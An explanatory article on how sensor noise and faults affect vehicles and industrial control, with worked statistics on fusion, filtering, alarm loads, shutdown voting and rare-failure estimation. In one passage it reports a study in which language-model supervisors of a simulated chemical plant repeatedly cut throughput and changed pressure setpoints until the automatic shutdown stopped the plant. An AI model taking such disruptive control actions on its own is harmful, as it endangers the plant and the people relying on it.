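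Tesla's argument rests on a real difficulty that simple rules do not solve. Suppose a camera and a radar each raise a false alarm in one reading in 10,000 and miss one obstacle in 1,000, with independent errors. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses one obstacle in a million, but false alarms double to 7.2 an hour. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, false alarms fall to about one every 2,800 hours, but the car misses one obstacle in 500. Under this second rule, if fog makes the camera miss 62% of obstacles, as in the earlier example, the car misses them too, even though its radar still works. The emergency braking in the two fatal Ford crashes also needed high confidence from camera and radar together.

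A better rule weighs each report by how reliable its sensor currently is. Suppose a radar echo makes an obstacle ten times as likely as an empty road, but the camera detects nothing. In clear weather, the camera would miss an obstacle only once in 1,000 readings, so its failure to detect one changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of an obstacle to 100 to 1 against. In fog, where the camera misses 62% of obstacles, the same result leaves the odds at about 6 to 1 in favour. The answer to Musk's question of which sensor should win therefore depends on the conditions, and the car must detect fog to choose correctly.

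Removing the radar avoids the conflict but also removes the evidence that something is wrong. With cameras alone, the car in this example would detect nothing and drive on. But an extra sensor whose stated variance is badly wrong can make the car's estimates worse, as the table shows. Tesla's objection is therefore a reasonable argument against poor fusion, but it does not show that good fusion is worse than cameras alone.

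The available records do not show which design is safer in practice. Electrek writes that Tesla removed radar against its engineers' advice, but this is a second-hand account. The nine FSD crashes show that a camera-only system can fail in glare, fog and dust without a timely warning, but not that radar would have prevented the crashes. The Ford crashes show that a car with both cameras and radar can also miss a stationary vehicle. The most useful evidence would be crash rates for similar cars with and without radar in the same weather.

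### Testing and improving fusion

Tian and colleagues showed that combining sensors does not by itself make a car tolerant of faults. They tested Baidu's Apollo system, which processes camera and lidar data with separate networks and then merges the results. They simulated damage to the sensors, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of position by a bumpy road, and interference from the surroundings, such as raindrops on a lens or headlights shining into the lidar's receiver. They simulated the raindrops by blending the affected pixels with random noise and varying how transparent the drops were.

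Trying every combination of fault, strength and traffic situation would have taken too long, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most harmful test cases and varies them to find worse ones. They also ran Apollo with and without each fault to exclude violations that would have happened anyway. They argue that earlier work on camera failures lacked this control.

More than 60% of the safety violations that the search found in simulation also occurred when the researchers reproduced the faults on a real Apollo vehicle, so most of them were not peculiar to the simulator. The algorithm searched specifically for harmful faults, so the 60% is not a failure rate for the car.

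Damage often affects only part of a sensor's view. A drop of water may spoil one corner of a car's camera image and leave the rest clear. If the car ignores the whole image, it loses any traffic light in the clear part, but if it trusts the whole image, the damaged corner can distort the planned path. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* argues that ordinary fusion networks handle this poorly because they weight data by its content and not by the physical condition of the sensor.

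The paper's alternative estimates a separate variance for each small region of the camera image and the lidar scan. During training, software damages clean camera data in one of eight ways or clean lidar data in one of five, and produces a map of the damage, with 0 for an untouched pixel and 1 for a destroyed one. The network learns from these maps to output a larger variance where the damage is worse.

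The network then reduces the influence of unreliable regions by multiplying each region's weight by e^(−ηV), where V is the region's estimated variance and η is a number learned in training. If η were 1, a region with a variance of 0.1 would keep 90% of its weight, and one with a variance of 3 would keep only 5%. A further step sets the overall weights of the camera and the lidar. Inverse-variance weighting also gives less weight to inputs with higher variance, but here the network learns both the variances and how strongly they reduce the weights.

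On long simulated routes in CARLA, the method drove better than the fusion networks it was compared with when the camera, the lidar or both were degraded. The researchers kept the test routes and the sampled fault strengths separate from training, and in one experiment they used generic patches of damage that did not match any named fault. That reduces the risk that the network had only memorised its training faults, but all of the damage was simulated. The network could assign too small a variance to a real fault that looks unlike the simulated ones, which is the harmful mistake in the table above.

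The network also outputs an uncertainty for its planned path, which increases when damage is severe or affects both sensors. Reweighting cannot help much then, because no reliable data remain to shift the weight to. The paper proposes passing this uncertainty to a separate safety controller, which could slow the car until its stopping distance is shorter than the reliable range of its sensors.

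## Noise in industrial control loops

A plant controller often has minutes to react, while a car has seconds. But the plant controller's loop may run for months without a break, so even a small sensor error can gradually push the process away from its target.

### How a plant controller works

The tank in the earlier examples should stay at 80 °C. A thermometer measures its temperature, and the controller compares the reading with the target, called the setpoint, and adjusts a steam valve. More steam warms the tank, which changes the next reading. Most plants run many such loops at once. The simulated reactor in *From Detection to Action* (2026) has three, which control the inflow, the liquid level and the temperature (through a coolant valve).

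Most of these loops use a PID controller, which adds up a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

u(t) = K_p·e(t) + K_i·∫e(t)dt + K_d·de(t)/dt

Here u is the command to the valve, and e is the setpoint minus the reading. Each K sets the strength of one term. With K_p at 2% of the valve's range per °C, a reading of 79 °C makes the proportional term open the valve by 2%. The integral term grows while the error lasts, so it removes small errors that the proportional term leaves. With K_i at 0.02, an error of 1 °C that lasts 100 s adds another 2%. The derivative term responds to how fast the reading changes. With K_d at 20, a reading that falls by 0.01 °C per second adds 0.2%, before the tank has cooled much.

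### Why rates of change are noisy

The controller has to estimate the rate of change from successive readings:

rate = [x(k) − x(k−1)] / h

Here x(k) is the current reading and h is the time between readings. Suppose each reading has an independent error of 0.1 °C and a new one arrives every 0.1 s. The difference between two readings contains both errors, so its typical error is √2 × 0.1, or 0.14 °C. Dividing by 0.1 s gives an error of about 1.4 °C per second. A tank that warms by 1 °C a minute changes by only 0.017 °C per second, so the noise is about 85 times as large as the actual rate of change.

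With the settings above, this noise makes the derivative term jump by about 28% of the valve's range at every reading. It moves the proportional term by 0.2% and hardly affects the integral term, because each reading's error adds only about 0.0002%. Control Guru's *Using Signal Filters in Our PID Loop* ranks the three terms' sensitivity to noise in the same order.

The tank's temperature barely responds to such fast jumps, because a large mass of liquid warms slowly. The valve takes most of the damage, since fast, large movements wear it out, and it is expensive to replace. According to Garpinger and Hägglund's *Robust PID Design with Adjustable Control Signal Noise Reduction*, PID is by far the most common controller in industry, but engineers generally switch off the derivative part, mainly to keep noise out of the command.

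Positive correlation between successive errors reduces the noise in a calculated rate of change, although it increases the noise in an average. If the correlation is 0.9, most of the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next, and the noise in the rate falls from 1.4 to 0.45 °C per second. A constant offset in the readings cancels completely.

Controllers trained by machine learning can have the same problem. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) trains one for a simulated polymer reactor with noisy measurements. Two of the controller's nine inputs are rates of change, which will carry amplified noise unless they are smoothed first.

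### Filtering and delay

A simple filter mixes each new reading with the previous filtered value:

y(k) = a·y(k−1) + (1 − a)·x(k)

Here y is the filtered value and a is a number between 0 and 1. For independent noise, the filter multiplies the variance by (1 − a)/(1 + a). If a is 0.9, this factor is 0.1/1.9, or 0.053. The filter multiplies the typical error by the square root of this factor, which cuts it to 23% of its original size, but it also adds about ten samples of lag. The table uses the thermometer above, and its last column shows how far the filtered value trails behind a steadily rising temperature.

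| a | Error in the temperature | Error in the rate of change | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 0.100 °C | 1.4 °C/s | None |
| 0.5 | 0.058 °C | 0.58 °C/s | 1 sample (0.1 s) |
| 0.9 | 0.023 °C | 0.10 °C/s | 9 samples (0.9 s) |
| 0.99 | 0.007 °C | 0.01 °C/s | 99 samples (9.9 s) |

Even with a = 0.9, the error in the rate is about six times the rate at which the tank warms. Only the heaviest filter in the table brings the error below the warming rate, and that filter has a lag of almost ten seconds.

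A lag of one second hardly matters for a tank that takes minutes to warm up. But if the lag is long compared with the speed of the process, the controller keeps correcting errors that no longer exist, and the loop may start to oscillate. Larsson and Hägglund explain that, in a controller with fixed settings, light filtering allows a quick reaction to disturbances but passes noise to the valve, while heavy filtering reduces the noise but slows the reaction. Control Engineering's *Fixing PID, Part 2* describes one compromise, which is to filter each term separately, with the heaviest filter on the derivative.

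A Kalman filter is a better compromise if engineers have a good model of the process. The simple filter in effect predicts that the temperature will stay the same, whereas a Kalman filter predicts how it will respond to the last valve movement, then corrects that prediction with the new reading, weighting the two according to their variances. Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, use one to give a learned controller cleaner estimates. They also criticise an earlier learned controller with a PID-like structure because it may not adapt to the noise that its derivative operations amplify.

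None of these filters removes a constant offset. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the integral term keeps adding steam until the reading returns to 80 °C, when the tank is actually at 85 °C. An alarm set at 90 °C on the same thermometer would not sound until the tank reached 95 °C. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) shows this effect in a simulation of a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. After a sensor developed an offset, the measured value still followed the target, but the true value did not.

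### Learned estimators

Some quantities are too slow or too expensive to measure continuously. Lin and colleagues point out that the quality of a batch product is usually known only after a laboratory analyses the finished batch. A virtual sensor, or soft sensor, is a model that estimates such a quantity from readings available immediately. If a controller acts on the estimate, errors in any of those readings can enter the control loop.

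Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested nine kinds of learned estimator on nine datasets. They injected ten types of fault into one sensor at a time, including noise, drift, stuck values and offsets of up to three times the sensor's normal standard deviation. Averaged over all models and datasets, stuck values did the most harm, raising the error by 92%. The mildest fault, which slightly compressed extreme readings, raised it by 7%.

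One of the datasets comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a test case since 1993. The models estimated one chemical concentration from 33 other variables. For six of the nine models, the faults raised the average error by no more than 1%.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the models had little accuracy to lose. Even with clean data, the error of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and was among the most accurate models on this plant, works out at 76% of the error from always guessing the average concentration. The result is also an average over faults in 33 sensors. If faults in one sensor made XGBoost no better than guessing, and faults in the other 32 had no effect, its average error would rise by less than 1%. At a quarter of the maximum fault strength, at least one combination of fault type and sensor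 did make it no better than guessing.

Randomly switching sensors off during training can reduce the harm from faulty sensors. If a separate detector then identifies a faulty sensor and replaces its reading with that sensor's average, the error rises by only 3.4% on average across the nine datasets. But this training raised the same network's error on clean data by about 27%, so a plant whose sensors rarely fail might be better off without it.

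The most accurate model on clean data may be a poor choice when sensors fail. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting models on four real datasets, one of them from a wind turbine. Some of the models with the lowest errors on clean data became much less accurate under sensor faults.

### Telling a fault from a disturbance

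Suppose the tank's reading suddenly drops by 2 °C. Colder liquid may have entered the tank, which is a disturbance the controller should correct. Alternatively, the thermometer may have developed an offset, in which case the controller should do nothing. The controller adds steam in both cases, and the records look almost the same:

| | Colder liquid enters | Thermometer reads 2 °C low |
|---|---|---|
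| First reading | 78 °C | 78 °C |
| Controller's response | Opens the steam valve | Opens the steam valve |
| Later reading | 80 °C | 80 °C |
| Later true temperature | 80 °C | 82 °C |

Only the last row differs, and the plant does not record that row without a second thermometer. Measuring the incoming liquid's temperature would also help.

The feedback loop hides some real changes from fault detectors too. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) tested a learned detector on 20 faults in the Tennessee Eastman process. Its mean ROC-AUC was about 0.77, so a randomly chosen faulty period scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 77% of the time. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the centers of the curves would be about one standard deviation apart, compared with 6.81 for the obstacle detector in the earlier example.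 The average includes both easy faults and very hard ones, such as faults 3, 9 and 15, which researchers widely regard as undetectable. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) explains that faults 3 and 9 affect the temperature of a stream in the plant. They are closer to disturbances than to broken equipment, and the control loops probably compensate for most of their effect.

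Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, try to separate the two cases by comparing each sensor with others. Correlated sensors do not always provide independent evidence, because they may share an instrument, or software may calculate one reading from another. The researchers therefore used a language model to analyse descriptions of the plant's variables in advance, to help choose which sensors to use for checking each reading. During operation, a small numerical model predicts each reading from the others. If one reading differs from its prediction much more than the rest do, the software moves it towards the prediction. If many readings differ from their predictions at once, the software treats this as a real change in the process and leaves them alone.

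In one test, eight learned models used data from a Chinese steel plant to predict the temperature of a ladle, a vessel for molten steel, during preheating. Injected sensor faults increased the models' errors 3- to 11-fold. With the correction, every model's error on the faulty data was smaller than its original error on clean data. But the correction would not help with every fault. If a failing power supply shifted many readings together, the software would probably treat the shift as a real change in the process.

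### How false alarms hide true ones

Noise can produce many alarms from a single harmless situation. Suppose an alarm sounds above 90 °C and the tank is at a steady 89.9 °C. If each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, 16% of the readings exceed the limit, and at ten readings a second the alarm starts about 80 times a minute. The usual remedy is a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the reading falls well below the limit, perhaps to 89 °C, so that the operator gets only one alarm.

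False alarms from different sensors also add up. Suppose a plant has 2,000 alarms, each of which sounds falsely once every 20 days, and one real emergency a month. The operators get 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 for each true one. Checking each for five minutes would take more than eight hours a day. Operators under this load learn that any given alarm is almost certainly false, and they start to silence alarms without checking them, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. They can then easily miss a true alarm even when the sensor and the software have worked correctly.

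A learned fault detector that checks the plant once a minute and has a false-alarm rate of 1% adds about 14 false alarms a day. Each alarm threshold, like the threshold for braking, has to balance false alarms against missed detections, but plant engineers also have to consider the total number of alarms, because the same few operators handle all of them.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

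In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones earn the most reward. For an industrial plant, the reward might be high when the product is good and steam use is low. The trained network turns sensor readings into valve movements.

Training the same algorithm repeatedly on the same task can produce very different controllers. Gu and colleagues trained controllers 50 times with each of three algorithms on a simulated industrial process. With two of the algorithms, each run either solved the task or failed badly, depending on its random starting point. One failed controller drove the output to 100 when the target was 70. The researchers then used two settings from the best learned controller in an ordinary PID controller, which performed about as well and far more reliably. They did not report a separate test of sensor noise.

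*Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) tested noise in a closed loop, but in a simulated fluid flow rather than a plant. The researchers extracted a simple control law from a learned controller and added Gaussian noise to the law's input signal. Noise equal to 59% of the signal's natural scale removed only about 5% of the controller's benefit. Because the noise was random, the result may not extend to an offset or a stuck sensor.

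Tests on real hardware show that learned controllers can cope with ordinary measurement errors. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used one to control the height of the hot gas in an experimental fusion device. In seven representative runs, it kept the typical error between 1 and 5 mm. It was about as accurate as the device's PID controller and used less control effort. The two controllers were also similarly accurate in an earlier simulation with imperfect measurements.

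ENEOS Materials, a Japanese producer of synthetic rubber, has also used a learned controller for several years on a distillation column that purifies butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the controller after training it on a simulator. It sets two valves that operators used to adjust by hand because conventional controllers had not worked. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it after a 35-day trial in early 2022 and about a year of operation. The company reports 40% less steam use than under manual control and stable operation while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C.

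According to plant staff in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, nervous operators telephoned during the trial to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff were not worried about safety, since the plant has separate safety instrumentation and they can switch back to ordinary control at any time. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several learned controllers were also running gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, with initial savings of 10 to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that removes acid gases. Both accounts come from the vendor, and neither gives figures for performance with faulty sensors.

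None of these studies or company accounts describes a plant accident traced to noise in a learned controller. This is weak evidence that no such accident has happened, because most of the studies are simulations and vendors have little reason to publicise accidents. Operating experience is also short. Yokogawa called the 2023 adoption the first of its kind in the world.

### Separate shutdown systems

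Hazardous plants generally have a safety shutdown system that is separate from the controller. If a steam-heated tank gets too hot, the shutdown system closes the steam supply whatever the controller commands. It should have its own thermometers, electronics and valve. If it shared the controller's thermometer, a reading stuck at 78 °C, below the target temperature, would make the controller add steam and would also prevent the shutdown. The valve usually has a spring that closes it when power fails, so a broken wire puts the tank in its safe state.

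The shutdown system can also limit the harm from a controller's wrong response to a fault. *OperAItor* (2026) tested language models that supervise a simulated chemical plant. In one case, a valve that regulates hydrogen pressure was deteriorating, and two versions of the software repeatedly reduced the plant's throughput and changed its pressure setpoints. These actions upset the balance between the reactor and a distillation column. About four hours into each run, after the original fault had gone, the liquid in a drum ran so low that the automatic shutdown stopped the plant.

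Shutdown systems contain noisy sensors too, and a needless shutdown is expensive and can be dangerous in itself. Engineers therefore often use three channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, and shut the plant down when at least two of them demand it. This is two-out-of-three voting. If each channel has a probability p of failing to respond to a real emergency, independently of the others, the vote fails when two or three channels fail:

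P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. The table compares this with simpler arrangements, assuming that each channel also has a 1% chance of sending a false shutdown signal.

| Shutdown rule | Misses a real emergency | Shuts down needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two channels | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three channels | 0.03% | 0.03% |

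As with the camera and radar, two channels reduce one error only by increasing the other. A third channel reduces both.

### Common-cause failures

The figures in the table assume that channels fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent channels at once. The same deposit may coat all three thermometers, or a technician may calibrate all three with the same faulty instrument.

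If 5% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures that disable all three channels, the probability of a common-cause failure is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. Each channel's other failures have a probability of 0.95%, and the formula gives a 0.027% probability that two or more channels have such failures together. The total is about 0.08%, so common-cause failures make the vote almost three times as likely to fail.

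After that, improving the channels or adding more helps little. If engineers add a fourth channel and still require two votes, independent failures almost disappear, but the total cannot fall below the 0.05% from common causes. It works better to reduce the shared causes by using different types of sensor, mounting them in different places and having different people calibrate them. Shared software is another risk, because three copies of the same learned model would probably make the same error on an unusual input.

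The vote has a 0.08% probability of failing in each emergency, so the danger also depends on how often the controller causes one. If the tank overheats once in ten years, the vote fails in an emergency about once in 13,000 years. If a new controller saves steam by running closer to the limit and the tank overheats once a month, the vote fails about once a century. The valve can fail too, so the real failure rates would be higher. Standards such as IEC 61508 limit how often a safety system may fail, but a plant that replaces its controller also needs a new estimate of how often the safety system will have to act.

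## Estimating the probability of a rare catastrophic error

If a controller overheats its tank once a month, engineers can soon work out the rate from the plant's records. A failure that should happen less than once in a human lifetime leaves almost no records, so they have to estimate its probability from tests in which it usually doesn't occur.

### Testing without a failure

Suppose a system runs for n hours without a failure, and every hour carries the same small probability of failure p, independently of the others. The probability of such a clean run is

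(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a system has probability p of failing in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the test would therefore have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. When a test produces none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

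Showing that a failure rate is below one in 100 million hours takes 300 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to accumulate them. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours driven, and the fleet would then need about 470 million hours in total.

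A small test cannot rule out rare hazards. Jha and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults into two driving systems and none caused a hazard, but that result is compatible with a hazard in up to 6 of every 10,000 such faults.

The bound also applies only to the system and conditions tested. If engineers change the software after 200 million hours, the count, strictly speaking, starts again. The hours have to be independent, and a thousand cars crossing the same foggy bridge on the same morning are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

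Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that test driving alone cannot show that driverless cars are safe before they go on sale, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the study, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

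### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo reports that it had driven almost that far, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver by the end of June 2026, though with paying passengers and not as a test before launch.

This is enough data to compare injury rates. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That is about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 expected at the human rate. Chance alone typically changes a count of 182 by less than 15%, so it cannot explain the difference. The human rate includes a correction for crashes unreported to the police, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

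An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, also found fewer crashes. The safety institute, which US insurers fund, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The count includes crashes that only damaged property, so the result does not contradict Waymo's larger reduction in injuries.

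Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. Using government figures, Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the US rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would lead to 2.8 deaths on average. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The table shows what different hypothetical death counts would imply.

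| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 294 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 465 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 617 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 760 million |

Even a record with no deaths would fall just short, because a fleet as dangerous as the average US driver would still have a 6% chance of covering this distance without one. The result also depends on the year chosen for comparison. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which is almost the same as the bound for zero deaths.

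The national rate is only a rough benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

The mileage is even weaker evidence about noise in particular. It combines many versions of the software, and Waymo notes that the cities it serves have no appreciable snowfall, so the record is not evidence of how the current version handles snow in a lidar scan. If the cars averaged 20 mph, they drove for about 14 million hours. The upper bound on the rate of a type of failure that has never occurred would then be about 22 in 100 million hours, far above the one in 100 million in the earlier example.

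### Multilevel splitting

Simulation costs much less than driving, but plain random sampling also needs a very large number of trials to measure a rare error. If a network makes a dangerous error on one noisy image in a million, engineers must test about 100 million noisy images to see about 100 errors, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting to reduce the work of estimating a very small probability. The method, which dates back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission, replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It requires a score that measures how close the network is to an error, not just whether it has made one.

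Suppose noise in a camera image makes a network's steering angle vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and an error of more than 4.75 degrees to the left is unsafe. The steering error to the left can serve as the score. The method then works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image 10,000 times and record the steering error each time. The largest tenth of the errors exceed about 1.28 degrees, which becomes the first level.
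2. Discard the 9,000 noisy images below the level, and copy the other 1,000 at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Alter the noise in each copy in many small random steps, and reject any step that takes the steering error back below the level. A further rule rejects some steps towards less likely noise, so that the copies keep the right distribution.
4. Find the largest tenth of the new errors, use them to set the next level, and repeat until the level reaches 4.75 degrees.

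| Stage | Level reached | Share of all noisy images beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28° | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2.33° | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.09° | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.72° | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.26° | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 4.75° | 1 in 1,000,000 |

At each stage, one image in ten passes the next level, given that it has passed the previous one. The probability of an unsafe error is the product of the six stages:

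0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Without the small steps, the second stage would contain only the same 1,000 noisy images, each repeated ten times on average, and the method would never find an error larger than the largest in the first sample.

With 10,000 images, the estimate of each stage's 10% probability has a relative error of about 3%, and the six errors combine to about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 185 million images for the same precision. But splitting moves each copy in small steps, and each step requires running the network again. Webb and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps per copy in most of their tests. At 1,000 steps, the example takes about 50 million runs, so the saving is less than fourfold.

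The advantage of splitting over plain sampling grows quickly as errors become rarer. For an error with a probability of one in a trillion, splitting needs 12 stages and about 110 million runs, while plain sampling would need nearly 100 trillion runs. These figures hold if the small steps make the copies practically independent.

If no noise can cause an error, the levels never reach the limit and the procedure would never end. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero, even though an error may still be possible.

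### How well splitting worked

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that uses six numbers describing the paths of two cars to predict whether they will collide. Earlier researchers had defined 500 properties that the network should satisfy. The network is small enough for formal verification, which proves whether any permitted input violates a property. Such an input exists for 172 of the properties.

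Splitting found violations of all 172 properties and none of the other 328, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes per property and missed 8 of the 172, even with 10 billion samples for each. By the rule of three, finding no violations in that many samples only shows that violations are rarer than about 3 in 10 billion, so it cannot distinguish a very rare violation from an impossible one.

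In this test, the researchers drew inputs uniformly from the permitted range, so a probability of one in a million means that violations fill a millionth of that range. It is not an accident rate, because inputs in real use might fall in that part of the range often or never.

The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million weights. Its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling and took 5 to 15 minutes each, while plain sampling took about an hour. In tests with smaller networks, larger images needed more small steps for the same accuracy. The estimates for the rarest errors could not be checked against plain sampling, because it found no such errors.

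Another experiment measured the probability of an error while a digit classifier was being trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel value. The training made errors less likely for random changes of up to 0.2. For changes of up to 0.3, the probability of an error began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data, which testing only with changes of up to 0.1 would not have shown.

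Splitting is less suitable for errors that occur suddenly. It works by following inputs that bring the network gradually closer to a catastrophic error, as when a steering error grows. A flipped exponent bit in a stored weight has no intermediate stage, because a bit is either flipped or not. With no gradual change to follow, the method may stop and give an estimated probability of zero even though a catastrophic error is possible.

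### Searching for likely failures

Stress testing searches for failures directly. A search for any failure at all tends to find absurd ones, such as a camera that goes black at the exact moment a child steps into the road. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely failure instead. At each moment of a simulated drive, the search program chooses a disturbance δ(t), and it tries to maximise

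Σ ln p(δ(t))

among all the sequences that end in a failure. Here p is the probability density of each disturbance under the assumed noise. The program often uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for unlikely disturbances.

Suppose a car leaves its lane if the errors in nine successive readings add up to six times the typical error of one reading. This could happen through a single error of that size and eight of zero, or through nine errors of two-thirds the typical size, all in the same direction. With independent Gaussian noise, the second sequence has about 9 million times the probability density of the first. A search for the most likely failure would therefore find the run of small errors, which a tester who tries only large, sudden disturbances would miss.

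The result is an example of a failure, not a failure rate. The most likely failure may have a probability of one in a billion, while a million less likely failures are together far more dangerous.

Importance sampling can estimate a real-world failure rate from a test that deliberately makes dangerous conditions more common. Suppose glare affects one drive in 2,000, but the simulator adds it to every second drive, which is 1,000 times as often. If 50 of 10,000 simulated drives end in a crash, all of them with glare, the test's crash rate is 0.5%. Dividing by 1,000 to correct for the extra glare gives an estimate of 5 crashes per million real drives. Webb and colleagues avoid this technique because it works poorly on inputs with many dimensions. If a test changes thousands of pixel values, the correction factors can vary so widely that a few samples dominate the estimate.

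### Injecting mistakes instead of noisy images

Simulating realistic camera images for millions of drives is slow, and the images may not resemble real ones. A perception error model works without images. It takes the true list of objects from the simulator, adds the kinds of mistakes a perception system makes, and passes the altered list to the planner. In that list, a pedestrian might disappear for half a second or appear 2 m too far away.

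An error model also has to reproduce how mistakes cluster in time. The earlier detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of readings. Its chance of missing ten given readings in a row is 1 in 10^20 if the misses are independent, but 1 in 260 if each miss makes the next one 90% likely. A model that matches only the average miss rate would therefore almost never produce the ten lost readings that made the example car hit the pedestrian at 62 km/h.

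Nascimento and colleagues review several ways to build such models. Some models learn from recorded data how errors persist over time, for instance with a hidden Markov model, which switches at random between states such as "detecting" and "missing". Others calculate errors only for objects that exist in the simulation, so they can delete or move a vehicle but may not be able to add one that isn't there.

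Their own framework can also add phantom objects. They call the injected mistakes hallucinations and test six types: the missing and phantom vehicles described earlier, blind regions, delays, and two kinds of position error. Across all types and settings, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times those of undisturbed runs.

| Injected mistake | Odds of a collision relative to undisturbed runs |
|---|---|
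| Blind region, 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 |
| View rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.81 |
| Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not significant) |

The individual effects behind these averages differ widely. Rotating the view 25° to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect, probably because all the crossing traffic came from the left. A delay of 0.58 s tripled the odds, while one of 0.29 s had no significant effect. Some of these results could easily be reversed at another junction.

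The test also has too few runs to estimate the collision rate precisely for any single setting. It covered 200 combinations of mistake, probability and persistence, with about 50 runs each. If none of 50 runs ended in a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 6%. For the same reason, the result for wrong distances does not show that they are harmless. The data are compatible with anything from a third fewer collisions to almost three times as many.

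More importantly, the researchers chose how often to inject each mistake, from 1% to 50%, and did not measure how often real cars make it. The full calculation has two parts:

P(collision) = Σ P(mistake) × P(collision | mistake)

The framework estimates the second factor in one simulated scene with a simplified controller. The first factor has to come from recordings of a real perception system in real weather. Those recordings contain few examples of the rarest mistakes, so estimating the first factor runs into the same shortage of data that simulation was meant to overcome.

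### When the assumed noise is wrong

Every simulated estimate relies on an assumption about the noise. More computing time reduces sampling error but cannot correct a wrong assumption. For very rare errors, even a small mistake in the assumption has a large effect on the estimate.

In the steering example, the probability of an unsafe error was one in a million. The table shows how this probability changes if the real noise differs slightly from the assumed noise.

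| Real noise | Unsafe errors per million images |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 1 |
| 10% stronger | 8 |
| 20% stronger | 38 |
| Three times as strong in one image in 1,000, otherwise as assumed | 58 |

The last row is the most worrying. Occasional bursts of interference might cause noise like this, which would raise the overall standard deviation by only 0.4%. An engineer who fitted a bell curve to the measured noise would see almost nothing wrong, but the true risk would be 58 times the estimate. The 7% sampling error from multilevel splitting is trivial by comparison.

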